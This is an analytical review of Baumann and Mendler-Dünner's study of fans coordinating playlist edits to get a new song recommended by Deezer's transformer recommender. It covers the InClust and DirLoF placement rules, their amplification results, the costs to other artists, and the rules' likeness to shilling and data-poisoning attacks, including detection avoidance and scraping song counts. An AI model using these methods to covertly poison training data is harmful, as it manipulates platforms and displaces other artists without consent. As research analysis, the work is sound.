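# Baumann and Mendler-Dünner on collective action in recommender systems

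## The problem, the recommender and the measure of success

In algorithmic collective action, users of a platform agree to change their own data to steer the platform's learning algorithm. Baumann and Mendler-Dünner (2024) simulated this for music streaming in *Algorithmic Collective Action in Recommender Systems*. A group controlling about 250 playlists out of a million added the same new song to each one, at a carefully chosen position. The recommender then suggested that song up to 25 times as often as its share of the playlists would predict. When groups of that size added the song at a random position, the recommender almost never suggested it.

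Joachim Baumann did the work as a doctoral student at the University of Zurich, during an internship at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems in Tübingen. Celestine Mendler-Dünner held posts there and at the ELLIS Institute Tübingen. They posted the paper on the preprint server arXiv in March 2024 and presented a short version at a workshop on algorithmic fairness in Mainz that July. The full paper appeared in December at NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences. Baumann (2025) includes the study as a chapter of the Zurich dissertation *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* and presents collective action there as an indirect remedy for unfair systems, because people who cannot alter a model can still alter the data it learns from.

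### How the recommender works

The recommender's task is automatic playlist continuation, which means recommending songs to follow those already in a listener's playlist. The songs it predicts from are called the seed context.

Baumann and Mendler-Dünner used a model that the streaming service Deezer had built and released. *A Scalable Framework for Automatic Playlist Continuation on Music Streaming Services* (Bendada, Salha-Galvan and colleagues, 2023) describes the model. It is built around a transformer, the type of neural network behind modern language models, with songs in a playlist taking the place of words in a sentence. In April 2022 Deezer switched a random group of its users to this model without telling them. Users in this group added 70% more of the recommended songs to their playlists than users who still had the old system, and Deezer then gave the new model to everyone.

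The model starts by giving every song a vector, which is a list of numbers (128 of them in the experiments that Bendada and colleagues published). Songs that tend to share playlists get similar vectors. An attention function, g, then takes the vectors of the songs in a playlist, in order, and turns them into a single vector for the whole playlist:

h(p) = g(h(s₁), h(s₂), …, h(sₙ))

Here h(s₁) is the vector of the first song, h(sₙ) that of the last, and h(p) that of the playlist. The model scores each song in the catalogue that is not already in the playlist by taking the inner product of the song's vector and the playlist's vector, which means multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up the results. The score is higher when the two vectors line up better. The service shows the K songs with the highest scores, best first.

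This last step is called top-K recommendation. The recommender shows the song ranked K but not the song ranked K+1, however close their scores. A small rise in score therefore makes no difference for most songs, but it can get a song just below the cutoff recommended.

The training procedure of Bendada and colleagues turns existing playlists into prediction exercises. It cuts a playlist of 50 songs after the first song, then after the second, and so on, which makes 49 exercises. In each exercise, the model receives the songs before the cut. Training raises the score of the song that actually came next and lowers the scores of songs drawn at random from outside the playlist. A song's position therefore determines which opening sequence the model is trained to continue with that song, so a collective can choose the sequence just by choosing where to place the song.

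The first stage of training produces the song vectors from a table with a row for every playlist and a column for every song. Each cell records only whether the song occurs in the playlist, not where. Moving a song from place 3 to place 30 therefore doesn't change the song vectors, but it does change the sequences used to train the attention function.

In the actual training procedure, Bendada and colleagues start with the vectors from the table, then adjust the song vectors and the attention function together on the exercises just described. Order matters in those exercises, so the song vectors can end up containing some information about position. When Baumann and Mendler-Dünner explain why placement works, they assume the song vectors contain no information about order, which is probably a fair approximation. Their measurements don't depend on this assumption, because they count recommendations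 from the fully trained model.

### Who gets recommended

Recommendations on streaming services go mostly to artists who are already popular. To measure this concentration, Baumann and Mendler-Dünner trained the Deezer model on playlists that no collective had altered and used it to continue 10,000 other playlists. Ten percent of artists received 80% of all recommendations. The Gini coefficient, which is 0 when every artist gets an equal share and close to 1 when one artist gets everything, was 0.87. The concentration was similar for songs, with 15% of them receiving 80% of the recommendations and a Gini coefficient of 0.80.

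Much of this imbalance mirrors people's playlists. Nearly half of the songs in the data occur in only one playlist, while the most common song occurs about 45,000 times, and no sensible recommender would give the two equal exposure. But the model also adds to the imbalance. Baumann and Mendler-Dünner found that common songs appear in recommendations about 1.8 times as often as they do in playlists, while many rare songs are never recommended. This makes it hard for new artists to be recommended, since a song has to be in playlists before the recommender will suggest it, and people mostly add songs they have already come across.

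Spotify offers artists promotion schemes such as Marquee and Discovery Mode, which Baumann and Mendler-Dünner compare to payola, the old practice of paying radio stations for airtime. The schemes are costly, aren't open to every artist, and don't guarantee recommendations. Collective action would instead rely on a few hundred committed fans, which a small artist may already have.

### From résumés to playlists

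The formal framework comes from an earlier paper, *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning* (2023), which Mendler-Dünner wrote with Moritz Hardt, Eric Mazumdar and Tijana Zrnic. The framework describes a firm that trains a model on data from a large population. A share α of that population forms a collective and agrees on a rule for changing its own data. The firm trains on the mixture of changed and unchanged data, and S(α) measures how well the collective then achieves its goal. The question is how large α has to be. In the paper's main experiment, a language model tagged almost 30,000 freelancers' résumés with IT skills, and the collective planted an unusual token in its members' résumés. Fewer than a hundred altered résumés brought near-perfect success when members could also change the skill labels, and a few hundred did when they could change only the text. Success meant that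 the model assigned the desired skill to résumés containing the token, so anyone who wanted to benefit had to plant the token again in the résumé that the trained model tagged. In the playlist study, members change only training playlists. At test time the recommender gets other people's ordinary playlists, with no marker in them, and the collective succeeds only if it still recommends the target song (the new song that the collective wants to promote). The task is easier in one respect, because the target song only has to make the top K, whereas the résumé model had to rank the desired label first.

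In an updated version of their survey *Performative Prediction* (2023), Hardt and Mendler-Dünner cite the playlist study, alongside work on raising prices on ride-hailing platforms, as an example of people using their data to get better terms from a platform.

### Measuring success

Pick a playlist at random from the platform and let the recommender continue it. S(α) is the probability that the target song is among the K songs that come back, given that a collective of size α has altered the training data:

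S(α) = Pr[ s* ∈ Rec_K(p) ]

In this formula s* is the target song, p is the randomly picked playlist, and Rec_K(p) is the set of K songs that the model recommends for it. A bigger collective will usually have more success, so to see what the members get for their effort Baumann and Mendler-Dünner divide by the size of the collective. They call the result amplification:

Amp(α) = (S(α) − S(0)) / α

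S(0), the success without any collective, is zero because the target song is new and does not occur in the original data. An amplification of 0 means that the collective's effort achieved nothing. At 1, the song appears in the same share of recommendation lists as of training playlists. Anything above 1 means that the collective has a disproportionately large influence for its size.

In the case from the start of this section, the collective controls 0.025% of the playlists and reaches an amplification of 25. Multiplying the two gives S(α) = 0.00025 × 25 = 0.00625, so the recommender suggests the song for about 0.6% of test playlists, or roughly 62 in every 10,000. That is a small number in absolute terms, but a lot for a song that nobody outside the collective has put in a playlist.

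Amplification measures the return on effort, so it can fall while the song's reach grows. In the workshop version, Baumann and Mendler-Dünner report that a collective with 1% of the playlists gets its song into 6% of continuations. Its amplification is only 6, but the song reaches about ten times as many playlists as in the example above.

Baumann and Mendler-Dünner do not state the value of K they used to measure success. In a side analysis they look at the top 50 songs. Bendada and colleagues had their models rank 500 songs in offline tests, while Deezer's live feature returns 100, of which a phone screen shows the first five before the user scrolls. The absolute amplification figures depend on K. Training playlists hold about 66 songs on average, so if K were 66, there would be about one recommendation per playlist entry, and an amplification of 1 would be average. If K were 500, the average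 would be between 7 and 8. A safer comparison is with how often the same model, with the same K, recommends other songs that are equally rare in the training data, and Baumann and Mendler-Dünner make that comparison as well. For any K, S(α) counts a song in last place on the list as a full success, and it does not measure whether anybody listened.

### The test set-up

The playlists come from the Spotify Million Playlist Dataset, which Spotify released for a recommendation contest in 2018. It holds one million playlists that US users made between 2010 and 2017, with more than two million different songs by nearly 300,000 artists. Deezer trained its live model on 25 million playlists of its own, which are private. The study therefore combines Deezer's design with older and smaller data from a competitor. It did not change any playlists on a running service.

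For each run, Baumann and Mendler-Dünner randomly set aside 20,000 playlists, half for testing and half for deciding when to stop training, and trained the model on the other 980,000. They gave the model only the first one to ten songs of each test playlist as seed context, and used the remaining hidden songs to check whether its recommendations were still good. They did five runs (five "folds"), each with a new random split and a new random collective, and averaged the results.

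The collectives ranged from 10 to 20,000 playlists, or from 0.001% to 2% of the data. Baumann and Mendler-Dünner count each playlist as one user, although real users often have several, so a collective of 250 playlists might include considerably fewer than 250 people. They also drew the members at random, whereas fans of a real band would tend to share a taste in music. For comparison, they ran simpler rules that add the song to the same number of playlists but put it at a random position, at a fixed position or at the end.

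Baumann and Mendler-Dünner trained a new model for every combination of rule, collective size and fold, using about six hours of GPU time each. The results therefore come from 1,195 actual training runs, not from estimates of what retraining would do. However, they are coarse for the smallest collectives. With 10 playlists, one extra recommendation among the 10,000 test playlists raises the amplification in that fold by 10 points, so a single chance recommendation can look like a strong effect. With 250 playlists, it adds only 0.4 points.

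## Where to place the song and how many playlists it takes

Members of the collective may make at most one edit to each playlist. Baumann and Mendler-Dünner call this rule the authenticity constraint. They define it with the Levenshtein distance, or edit distance, which is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements that turn one list into another. If μ(p) is the playlist that a member ends up with after changing playlist p, the constraint is:

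Lev(p, μ(p)) ≤ 1 for every playlist p

Adding the target song uses up the one edit allowed, so the other songs stay in their original order. The limit rules out moving an existing song, because that takes a deletion and an insertion. Members therefore never reorder their own songs, even though the paper's subtitle mentions "reordering playlists". The limit also rules out earlier attacks on recommenders, which make larger changes to playlists. It doesn't require members to like the song they add.

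The only thing left to decide is where in each playlist the song goes.

### Why it pays to agree on a place

In the first version of the paper, Baumann and Mendler-Dünner explain the benefit of coordination with a simplified recommender. For any seed context, it recommends the K songs that most often followed that context in the training data. The target song only has to overtake the song in place K to be recommended.

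In an invented example, a context occurs 1,000 times in the training data, and the Kth-ranked song follows it 5 times. The collective's ten members have playlists that contain 10 of those 1,000 occurrences. If all ten put the target song right after the context, it follows the context 10 times and makes the top K. If each member instead picks one of 50 positions at random, the expected number of placements after this context is 10 × 1/50 = 0.2. The most likely number is zero, and it takes six to pass the Kth-ranked song. The other placements end up after other contexts, probably too few after any one of them to get the song recommended.

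A collective with a share α of all playlists also has about the same share of the occurrences of any context. By placing the target song after each of them, it can raise the song's probability after that context by up to α. Random placement in playlists of L songs raises it by only about α/L. An increase that leaves the probability below the cutoff brings no recommendations, so a factor of L can make the difference between none and many.

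Real playlists rarely start with exactly the same songs, and the Deezer model compares vectors instead of counting sequences. A collective therefore has to find contexts that the model treats as similar, or contexts where the target song has little competition.

### Two placement rules and a hybrid

Baumann and Mendler-Dünner propose two rules, InClust and DirLoF, one for each of these aims. The table applies both to three invented playlists, with T as the target song. Song C is the most common song in the collective's playlists. Songs A, F and G are each the song in their playlist that appears least often across all the training data.

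| Original playlist | After InClust | After DirLoF |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D | A, B, **T**, C, D | A, **T**, B, C, D |
| E, C, F | E, **T**, C, F | E, C, F, **T** |
| G, H, C, I | G, H, **T**, C, I | G, **T**, H, C, I |

For InClust, members pool their playlists and count how often each song appears. They insert T directly before every occurrence of the most common song, which is C here. They repeat this for any playlists without C, using the next most common song, until every playlist contains T.

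InClust works on clusters of similar contexts. The model learns in training to continue openings such as "A, B" and "G, H" with C, so it gives them vectors that line up with C's vector. The openings are therefore similar to each other, and every placement of T before C helps raise T's score for the whole cluster. T doesn't have to outscore C, because it only needs a place in the top K.

For DirLoF, members find out how often each song occurs in the full training data and insert T right after the rarest song in each playlist. Nearly half of all songs occur in only one playlist, so many playlists contain a song that no other playlist has. After such a song, T is the only continuation in the training data, and a single placement can outweigh everything else the model has learned about that context. Members can't find these songs by counting songs in their own playlists, because most songs occur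 only once in a small collective's playlists, including many that are common elsewhere. The results below assume that the collective knows the exact counts, which in practice it would have to estimate.

This explanation of DirLoF is incomplete. If a song occurs only in a collective member's playlist, that exact context can't recur in a test playlist. T must be reaching other listeners because the model gives some of their playlists vectors similar to that context's. Baumann and Mendler-Dünner examine how placements affect the model's scores for InClust but not for DirLoF, so it is less clear why DirLoF works on new playlists.

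The hybrid rule uses InClust for playlists that contain a song occurring at least ten times in the collective, and DirLoF for the rest. The most common song in the data is in about 4.5% of playlists, so a collective with 200 playlists would have about nine copies of it, just under the threshold. At that size the hybrid is almost the same as DirLoF. In a collective with 10,000 playlists, the hybrid used 157 common anchor songs and 2,784 rare ones per run. If each rare anchor served one playlist, InClust placed the song in about 7,000 of the 10,000. Baumann and Mendler-Dünner report in the first version of the paper that the hybrid did better than random placement at every size.

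### Results by size of collective

The table gives the average amplification over five runs for three sizes of collective, with the standard deviation in brackets.

| Where members put the song | 200 playlists (0.02%) | 1,000 playlists (0.1%) | 2,000 playlists (0.2%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the rarest song (DirLoF) | 22.82 (6.21) | 16.38 (7.37) | 10.73 (2.66) |
| At random | 0.00 (0.00) | 3.36 (4.45) | 4.32 (2.90) |
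| At random in the first ten places | 0.00 (0.00) | 0.00 (0.00) | 0.03 (0.03) |
| Always eighth | 0.00 (0.00) | 0.02 (0.04) | 0.07 (0.08) |
| Always first, second, fourth or sixth | 0.00 (0.00) | 0.00 (0.00) | 0.00 (0.00) |

DirLoF works with very few playlists. In the first version of their paper, Baumann and Mendler-Dünner note that studies of data poisoning (attacks that tamper with training data) usually alter 1% or more of the data and seldom look at less than 0.5%. With 200 playlists, DirLoF uses 0.02% of the data.

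As the collective grows, DirLoF's amplification falls but the song's reach rises. The song gets about 46 recommendations per 10,000 test playlists with the smallest collective in the table, 164 with the middle one and 215 with the largest, so the second thousand playlists add much less than the first. This is probably because new placements increasingly reach listeners who already get the song recommended.

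The standard deviations are large, and with only five runs, the drop from 22.8 to 16.4 could be chance. The drop from 22.8 to 10.7 and DirLoF's lead over random placement at each of the three sizes are much harder to explain that way. Random placement with 1,000 playlists has a standard deviation larger than its average, so it did well in some runs and achieved little or nothing in others. The first version of the paper stated that random placement had no success up to this size, while the final version calls it "largely ineffective".

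Putting the song at the same position in every playlist fails almost completely. A song in first place doesn't follow anything, so the model is never trained to predict it. For later places, agreeing on a number clearly isn't enough, because the eighth place, for example, follows different music in every playlist. Baumann and Mendler-Dünner found that random placement within the first ten places did much worse than random placement anywhere in the playlist. They don't explain this result, which is puzzling because the seed contexts in the test have at most ten songs, and that would seem to favour placements near the start.

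InClust needs a larger collective. It starts to work at about 0.1% of playlists, and at 2% its amplification is about 10, compared with 1.8 for an ordinary song that is equally common. At 2%, the recommender suggests the target song for about 20% of test playlists and the ordinary song for 3.6%. But 2% is 20,000 playlists, and the most common song in the dataset is on only about 45,000. A song on 20,000 playlists is already a hit, so this result matters less for unknown artists than the DirLoF results do.

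All these figures are for one collective acting alone. In *Algorithmic Collective Action with Two Collectives* (2025), Karan, Karahalios and colleagues had two groups alter the same training data, and one group's success fell by as much as 75%.

### 25 times, 40 times and 60 playlists

Baumann and Mendler-Dünner give two main numbers that are easy to mix up. The 25 is the target song's amplification, while the 40 compares the target song with an average song that occurs in equally many playlists. Together they imply that the average song has an amplification of about 25/40, or 0.6. In the first version's discussion, Baumann and Mendler-Dünner mistakenly describe the 25 as a comparison with an average song.

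The 40 is so high partly because the recommender does little for rare songs in general. The advantage is smaller for common songs, where InClust's 10 is a little over five times the usual 1.8. An average rare song still does better than a target song that 200 members place at random, which gets no recommendations. This is probably because listeners usually put a song next to similar music, while the simulated members have unrelated playlists.

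The paper is also inconsistent about how small a collective can be. The abstract reports the factor of 40 for collectives with less than 0.01% of the training data, which is fewer than 100 playlists, and Baumann repeats this in the dissertation. The introduction reports an amplification of 25 for "as few as 60 playlists", but the results section reports it for 0.025%, or about 250 playlists. The main chart covers both sizes, and its caption reports an amplification of up to 25 for "tiny collectives" without giving a number of playlists.

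These statements are compatible if amplification is already close to 25 at 60 playlists and stays there up to 250. A peak at one end would be hard to distinguish from this in the data, because with 60 playlists, an amplification of 25 amounts to 15 recommendations in 10,000 test playlists, and one recommendation changes a run's result by 1.7 points. For a very small collective, the 22.8 at 200 playlists is safer to quote because it comes with a standard deviation.

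### Does position make the difference?

Baumann and Mendler-Dünner checked how InClust works in a separate experiment with a collective of 1.1%. They picked the three most common songs in the collective's playlists as anchors and inserted the target song before them, then compared this with inserting it at random positions in the same playlists. They didn't change playlists that had none of the three anchors. The target song was therefore in the same playlists both times. The first stage of training ignores order, so it produced the same song vectors, and any difference in the results had to come from the target song's position.

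They then found that, for the contexts that came before the anchors, the target song's scores were mostly high enough for the top 50 with InClust but generally not with random placement. The anchors kept their scores in both cases, so the target song joined them near the top of the ranking without pushing them down.

The model had seen these contexts in training, so high scores on them could have come from memorization. But InClust also beat random placement on test playlists the model had never seen, whether the collective used one, two or three anchors. A song can therefore be linked to several clusters at once, which helps explain why InClust's amplification keeps growing as the collective gets larger.

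### Changing the model and the length of training

Members can follow either rule without knowing the model's weights or architecture. Both rules rest on the assumption that a well-trained model gives high scores to songs that often follow a context in the training data. Baumann and Mendler-Dünner tested how much the model's settings matter by retraining it for a collective of 1,000 playlists. They varied the number of attention heads (units that process the playlist in parallel), the learning rate (the size of each training step), and dropout and weight decay, two techniques that keep a model from fitting its training data too closely.

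| Model settings | DirLoF | Random placement |
|---|---|---|
| Deezer's published settings | 16.38 (7.37) | 3.36 (4.45) |
| 4 attention heads instead of 8 | 18.47 (9.03) | 1.12 (2.15) |
| Half the learning rate | 21.77 (1.67) | 0.23 (0.52) |
| More dropout | 16.13 (10.07) | 2.63 (5.67) |
| More weight decay | 26.32 (4.38) | 2.69 (2.96) |
| All four changes | 27.92 (5.53) | 2.69 (3.41) |

DirLoF far outperformed random placement with all six model settings, but its average amplification ranged from 16 to 28. Baumann and Mendler-Dünner's conclusion that their strategies are insensitive to the details of the model is therefore too strong. The published settings gave one of the lowest values, so 25 isn't an upper limit. It is also a little surprising that neither dropout nor weight decay clearly weakened DirLoF, since both should do so if it depends on the model memorising single playlists. All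 six models share Deezer's basic design, and Baumann and Mendler-Dünner didn't test the strategies on a different kind of recommender.

The length of training matters more. After one epoch, or one full pass through the training data, DirLoF had an amplification of 0.02. It reached 8.0 after two epochs, 19.5 after eight and 25.8 after twelve, then fell to 15.0 after sixteen and 16.4 after eighteen, when training ended. Random placement averaged 4.1 after one epoch, but this lead seems to come from a single run, because its standard deviation of 9.2 is what five runs produce when one has all the success and the other four have none.

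The early figures support the assumption of a well-trained model, because a model that hasn't learned which songs follow which can't respond to where members place their song. The later figures don't show that more training always helps the collective. The drop after twelve epochs could be chance, since the standard deviation there is 10.3. But neither the longest training nor the settings that Deezer's researchers found best for recommending songs gave the collective its best result.

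### What the song might earn

Baumann and Mendler-Dünner use a song with 10,000 streams to illustrate how an artist might benefit. At $0.004 per stream, the song earns $40, which they multiply by an amplification of 25 to get $1,000. The first version of the paper presents this increase without qualification as a result of the amplification. The final version calls the example "purely illustrative" because royalties depend on the platform and its payment model.

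The bigger problem is multiplying streams by the amplification, which isn't a ratio of streams after the collective's action to streams before. The target song is new and had no recommendations before the action, so there is no earlier count to multiply by 25. Artists also get streams from searches, albums and fans' own playlists, and a change in recommendations doesn't multiply those.

An extra $960 would require 240,000 more streams. With 250 playlists in the collective, the recommender suggests the song for about 0.6% of the playlists it continues. If one in ten of these suggestions led to a stream (an invented and probably generous figure), the platform would have to continue about 380 million playlists to reach that total. The study has no data on how many playlists a platform continues. The factor of 40 would be a better multiplier than 25, because it compares the song's recommendations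 with those a song in equally many playlists normally gets. But it would apply only to streams that come from recommendations, and a rare song starts with very few of those.

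## What it costs the platform, other artists and listeners

A recommendation list has a fixed number of places, so whenever the target song gets in, another song drops out. Baumann and Mendler-Dünner examined who loses out from this, mainly for the hybrid strategy and for collectives that control around 1% of playlists or more. An unknown artist's fans would probably control far fewer.

### The platform

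They trained the recommender with and without the collective and compared how well it guessed the hidden songs of the test playlists. They used three measures:

- R-precision is the share of recommended songs that are among the hidden ones, with some credit for other songs by the right artists.
- NDCG (normalized discounted cumulative gain) also rewards the model for putting hits near the top. In the usual formula, a hit in place i counts 1/log₂(i + 1), which is 1 for first place and about 0.16 for 70th. Dividing the sum by the best possible sum gives a score between 0 and 1.
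- Clicks is the number of batches of ten songs a listener has to load to find one hit, so lower is better.

All three measures barely changed. In the first version of the paper, Baumann and Mendler-Dünner report that NDCG fell by less than 0.0008 even for collectives with more than 3% of the playlists. The model's NDCG is about 0.35 on members' own playlists, so this is a loss of roughly 0.2%. The target song is new and can't be among the hidden songs, so the measures count every recommendation of it as a miss.

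The loss was bound to be small because the target song makes up so few of the recommendations. In the first version, each recommendation list is as long as the hidden part of its playlist. The paper's totals imply about 70 songs per list, or 700,000 recommendations for the 10,000 test playlists. A collective with 1% of the playlists gets about 600 of these for its song, fewer than one in a thousand.

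Baumann and Mendler-Dünner compared this loss with a simulation they call a conservative adversarial baseline. The target song gets the same number of recommendations, but each one replaces only the first relevant song in the list. This lowers NDCG about 15 times as much as the hybrid strategy does. They call the baseline conservative because they expect real attacks to do more damage, but they didn't run one. In the paper's first version, they explain that existing attacks don't work on transformers, need several target songs in one playlist, or change what users feed into the finished model instead of its training data. Replacing the first relevant song every time is about the most damage a single inserted song can do, so almost any method would look good by comparison.

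In the final version, for collectives with more than 3% of the playlists, recommendation quality falls as much as it would if fewer than 15% of the target song's recommendations had replaced a relevant song. Baumann and Mendler-Dünner inferred this from quality scores rather than by counting displaced songs, and they don't state which measure they used. If it was NDCG, the real share could be much higher, because losing a relevant song from the bottom of a list lowers the score only about a sixth as much as losing one from the top.

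Even taken at face value, a figure as low as 15% is unsurprising. The R-precision on members' playlists is 0.28, so a song that displaced others at random would replace a relevant one less than a third of the time. A new song usually displaces the last-ranked one, which is less likely than most to be relevant.

The claim also doesn't fit the paper's stated range of experiment sizes, which ends at 2%. Larger runs probably exist, since the quality chart's axis extends to 3% and the axis of a chart on InClust's anchor songs extends to 10%, but the paper doesn't describe them. Within the stated range, the total loss should be smaller because the song appears in fewer lists, but the share of its recommendations that displace a relevant song could be the same or higher.

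Baumann and Mendler-Dünner also calculated the scores as if everyone who got the target song wanted it. Quality then goes up, because every new recommendation counts as relevant. The truth is presumably somewhere between the two calculations. If 15% of the new recommendations displace a relevant song, overall quality doesn't fall as long as at least about 15% of the people who get the target song like it. Baumann and Mendler-Dünner couldn't measure whether that many would, because the target song is only an entry in a dataset.

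None of these measures includes money. Spotify sells promotion to artists, and fans who get a similar result for free could reduce that income.

### Other artists

The platform might gain from a good new song, but other artists can only lose recommendations to it. Baumann and Mendler-Dünner therefore treat the effect on artists as zero-sum, holding the total number of recommendations constant. They counted how often the model recommended each song with and without a collective of 1%. The table gives averages per song over five runs, with 95% confidence intervals.

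| Songs | Number of songs | Recommendations without the collective | Change with the collective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common anchor songs | 157 | 360.94 ± 11.29 | +2.68 ± 3.74 |
| Rare anchor songs | 2,784 | 0.09 ± 0.02 | −0.00 ± 0.01 |
| All other songs | 2,246,756 | 0.29 ± 0.00 | −0.00 ± 0.00 |

They conclude that there is no evidence of a systematic change for any other songs, including the anchors. But the table couldn't have shown one for the 2.2 million songs in its last row. If all 600 or so of the target song's recommendations came from these songs, the average loss would be 0.0003 per song, which rounds to zero. The average would be the same whether 600 songs lost one recommendation each or ten songs lost 60 each. For it to appear as even −0.01, these songs would have to lose more than 11,000 recommendations, almost 19 times what the target song gained.

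A chart of the same effect has a similar problem. For one of the five runs, it sorts songs into 50 evenly spaced bins by how common they are and plots the average change in each bin. The most common song is on about 45,000 playlists, so if the bins are evenly spaced by number of playlists, the first bin holds every song on fewer than about 900. The dataset has about 66 million playlist entries, so at most 74,000 songs can occur 900 times or more. At least 96% of all songs, including nearly all those by unknown artists, would then be averaged together in the first bin.

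The error bars don't help much either. They are confidence intervals for the average, so in a bin of two million songs they can be tiny even if a few songs lost all their recommendations. The chart is more informative about very common songs, because their bins hold far fewer songs. Baumann and Mendler-Dünner also point out that no other song changed nearly as much as the target song. That is reassuring for stars, but a small artist may have only five recommendations, and losing all of them would still count as a small change.

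Most songs get no recommendations, so they have none to lose. The songs that lose recommendations are probably those that often barely make the list, since the target song pushes out the one in last place. The study doesn't identify these songs, and some may be by the same kind of artist that collective action is supposed to help. A list of the songs and artists with the largest losses would show whether they are, if it also included how much their recommendation counts vary when the platform retrains the model on unchanged data.

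Baumann and Mendler-Dünner have made their claim about harm to other songs and artists more cautious over time. In the first version, they wrote that "the costs are evenly distributed among other artists", which their data can't establish. They also noted in that version that songs similar to the target song gained a little, so the remaining songs must have lost somewhat more than the target gained. In the NeurIPS version, they wrote that the strategy does not harm specific songs or artists disproportionately. In the final version, they wrote only that there is no indication of such harm. That is accurate, but the analysis was unlikely to detect disproportionate harm among less common songs.

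### Members and other listeners

Members have to accept one extra song in each playlist. To test whether members' recommendations also get worse, Baumann and Mendler-Dünner returned to the experiment with three common anchor songs and a collective of 1.1%. They gave the model the songs before the insertion point and checked how well it predicted the songs that originally followed.

| Training data | NDCG | R-precision | Clicks |
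|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 0.35 | 0.28 | 1.43 |
| Target song at random positions | 0.34 | 0.28 | 1.50 |
| Target song placed by InClust | 0.35 | 0.28 | 1.42 |

The margin of error for clicks is 0.1, so the differences in that column could be chance. By these measures, members lose nothing.

This was a fairly easy test, though, because InClust puts the target song just before a very common song, so the correct continuation always included a song that the model recommends readily. Baumann and Mendler-Dünner didn't report the same check for DirLoF, the rule a small group of fans would use. They also conclude that members get the same variety of songs as before, but their three measures are all of accuracy, and none of them measures variety.

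For the same seed context, the top 50 recommendations with and without the collective had about 80% of their songs in common, so around ten songs were different. Baumann and Mendler-Dünner attribute the differences to the model's instability, which is plausible because the overlap was about the same whether members placed the song using InClust or at random. But they don't compare two models trained on the same unaltered playlists, which would show how much the recommendations vary without a collective.

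Listeners outside the collective see no change until the platform retrains its model. The system then recommends the target song to some of them. They never agreed to this, and the members chose the song's position to influence the model rather than because it fitted there. The only evidence on how these listeners fare is the small change in average recommendation quality across all test playlists.

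Baumann and Mendler-Dünner say that a perfect measure of user satisfaction is outside the scope of their work. Hidden songs show only what people once added to a playlist, not whether someone skips the target song, likes it unexpectedly, or trusts the recommendations less afterwards. Skips could also hurt the collective, because a platform that learns from them might soon stop recommending the song. Measuring any of this would take a live test like the one Deezer ran when it introduced the model.

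### Is it an attack?

The strategy is technically close to a shilling attack, a form of data poisoning that *A Deep Dive into Fairness, Bias, Threats, and Privacy in Recommender Systems* (2024) defines as injecting fake user profiles to manipulate the recommendations of specific items. Baumann and Mendler-Dünner argue that their approach is different because the members are real users who add a single song to playlists they already have and need to know very little about the model.

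The most important of these differences is that the users are real. A fan group has to persuade people to take part, while someone using fake accounts only has to create them. But the training data doesn't show this difference, so the same edits to the same 250 playlists have the same effect on the model whether 250 fans or one person makes them.

Limiting each member to one insertion keeps the playlists pleasant to listen to. It probably also makes the edits harder for a platform to detect. Attackers want to avoid detection too, and *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses in Recommender Systems* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) describes stealth as essential to a successful attack.

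Attacks and the playlist strategies differ less in the knowledge they require. *Towards Robust Recommendation* (2024) lists black-box attacks, in which the attacker knows neither the model's structure nor its parameters. Some attacks are also about as simple as the playlist strategies. In the bandwagon attack, which Wang and colleagues trace back to 2014 or earlier, the attacker links the target item to popular items, much as InClust places the target song next to common songs. DirLoF needs no knowledge of the model, but it does need song counts from outside the collective.

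Wang and colleagues distinguish attacks that degrade a whole recommender from attacks that promote or demote particular items. Promoting one song is an aim of the second kind, and someone with that aim has no reason to make the other recommendations worse. The strategy could therefore still be an attack even if it does little damage to overall quality.

Baumann and Mendler-Dünner conclude that collective action can be effective "while not necessarily being adversarial", and Baumann repeats this in the dissertation. Their results support the claim for a single collective if "adversarial" means making the platform's recommendations noticeably worse. But if it means manipulating the model without the platform's agreement, the strategy is adversarial however little damage it does. They also place the strategy among "adversarial feature feedback loops" in their overview of related work, using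 a category from an earlier paper that Baumann co-wrote.

Acting without the platform's consent isn't necessarily wrong. Karan and colleagues object to calling users who do this "attackers" and platforms "defenders", because these words imply that the system is good for everyone and worth defending. Artists and listeners never agreed to a recommender that favours popular artists so heavily. Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata (2025) also argue on theoretical grounds, in *Can Users Fix Algorithms?*, that the interests of the platform and the collective may partly coincide. But these points answer only the platform's objections, not those of an unknown artist who loses places to the target song. That artist didn't design the recommender and has as little power over it as the collective's members do.

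## What the result says about users' power

Baumann and Mendler-Dünner argue from their playlist experiments that users have some power over recommenders, even though they can't inspect or edit them. Recommenders learn from data that users produce, and users control much of that data, including which songs are in their playlists and in what order. When enough users change their data in the same way, the model learns something different.

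In the dissertation, Baumann contrasts collective action with the usual ways of making a model fairer, which are to correct the training data, change the learning algorithm or adjust the model's decisions afterwards. Unlike collective action, all three need the developer's cooperation, which is unlikely if the developer has other goals.

The simulations support the argument about users' power only for the narrow goal of getting a new song recommended. The platform still decides which data to use, what the model should optimise and when to retrain it. Baumann also writes that small collectives can counteract popularity bias, but the study measured inequality between artists only when there was no collective. Even a collective with 1% of the playlists gains too few recommendations to change overall inequality much.

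Mendler-Dünner and five others organised a day-long workshop on algorithmic collective action in December 2025, according to NeurIPS's programme, *Algorithmic Collective Action* (2025). The workshop's website, ACA Workshop, gives examples of real campaigns: DoorDash drivers withheld their labour to raise their pay, artists posted "No AI Art" images on DeviantArt, and users moved together from X to Bluesky. These campaigns only work if the company notices them, because they rely on pressure. The playlist strategies work through the model and are probably most effective undetected. They can get a song recommended, but they give the platform no reason to negotiate over royalties or change its recommender.

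### What a fan group would need

InClust needs only the members' own playlists, which they could pool through an app. DirLoF is harder to use because it needs song counts that the platform doesn't publish.

Baumann and Mendler-Dünner tested how well DirLoF works with incomplete counts. A collective with 1% of the playlists that could also see 1% of the remaining training data reached about 30% of the amplification it would have with exact counts. With 10% of the remaining data, it reached over half.

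A collective that sees only a small sample of playlists can mistake a common song for a rare one. Suppose a member's playlist contains a song that is also on 50 other playlists. If the collective can see 2% of all playlists, including its own, there is more than one chance in three that it sees none of those 50. The song then looks unique, and the member may wrongly choose it as the anchor. Baumann and Mendler-Dünner found that collectives with less information chose anchors that were more common.

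Stream counts worked better. Spotify shows them in its web player but doesn't provide them through its official interface for outside programs, so Baumann and Mendler-Dünner wrote a scraper to collect them. With these counts, a collective with 1% of the playlists reached over 85% of the amplification it would get with full information, and one with 0.1% reached about half. The counts were from 2024 and the playlists from 2010 to 2017, so a group with up-to-date counts might do better.

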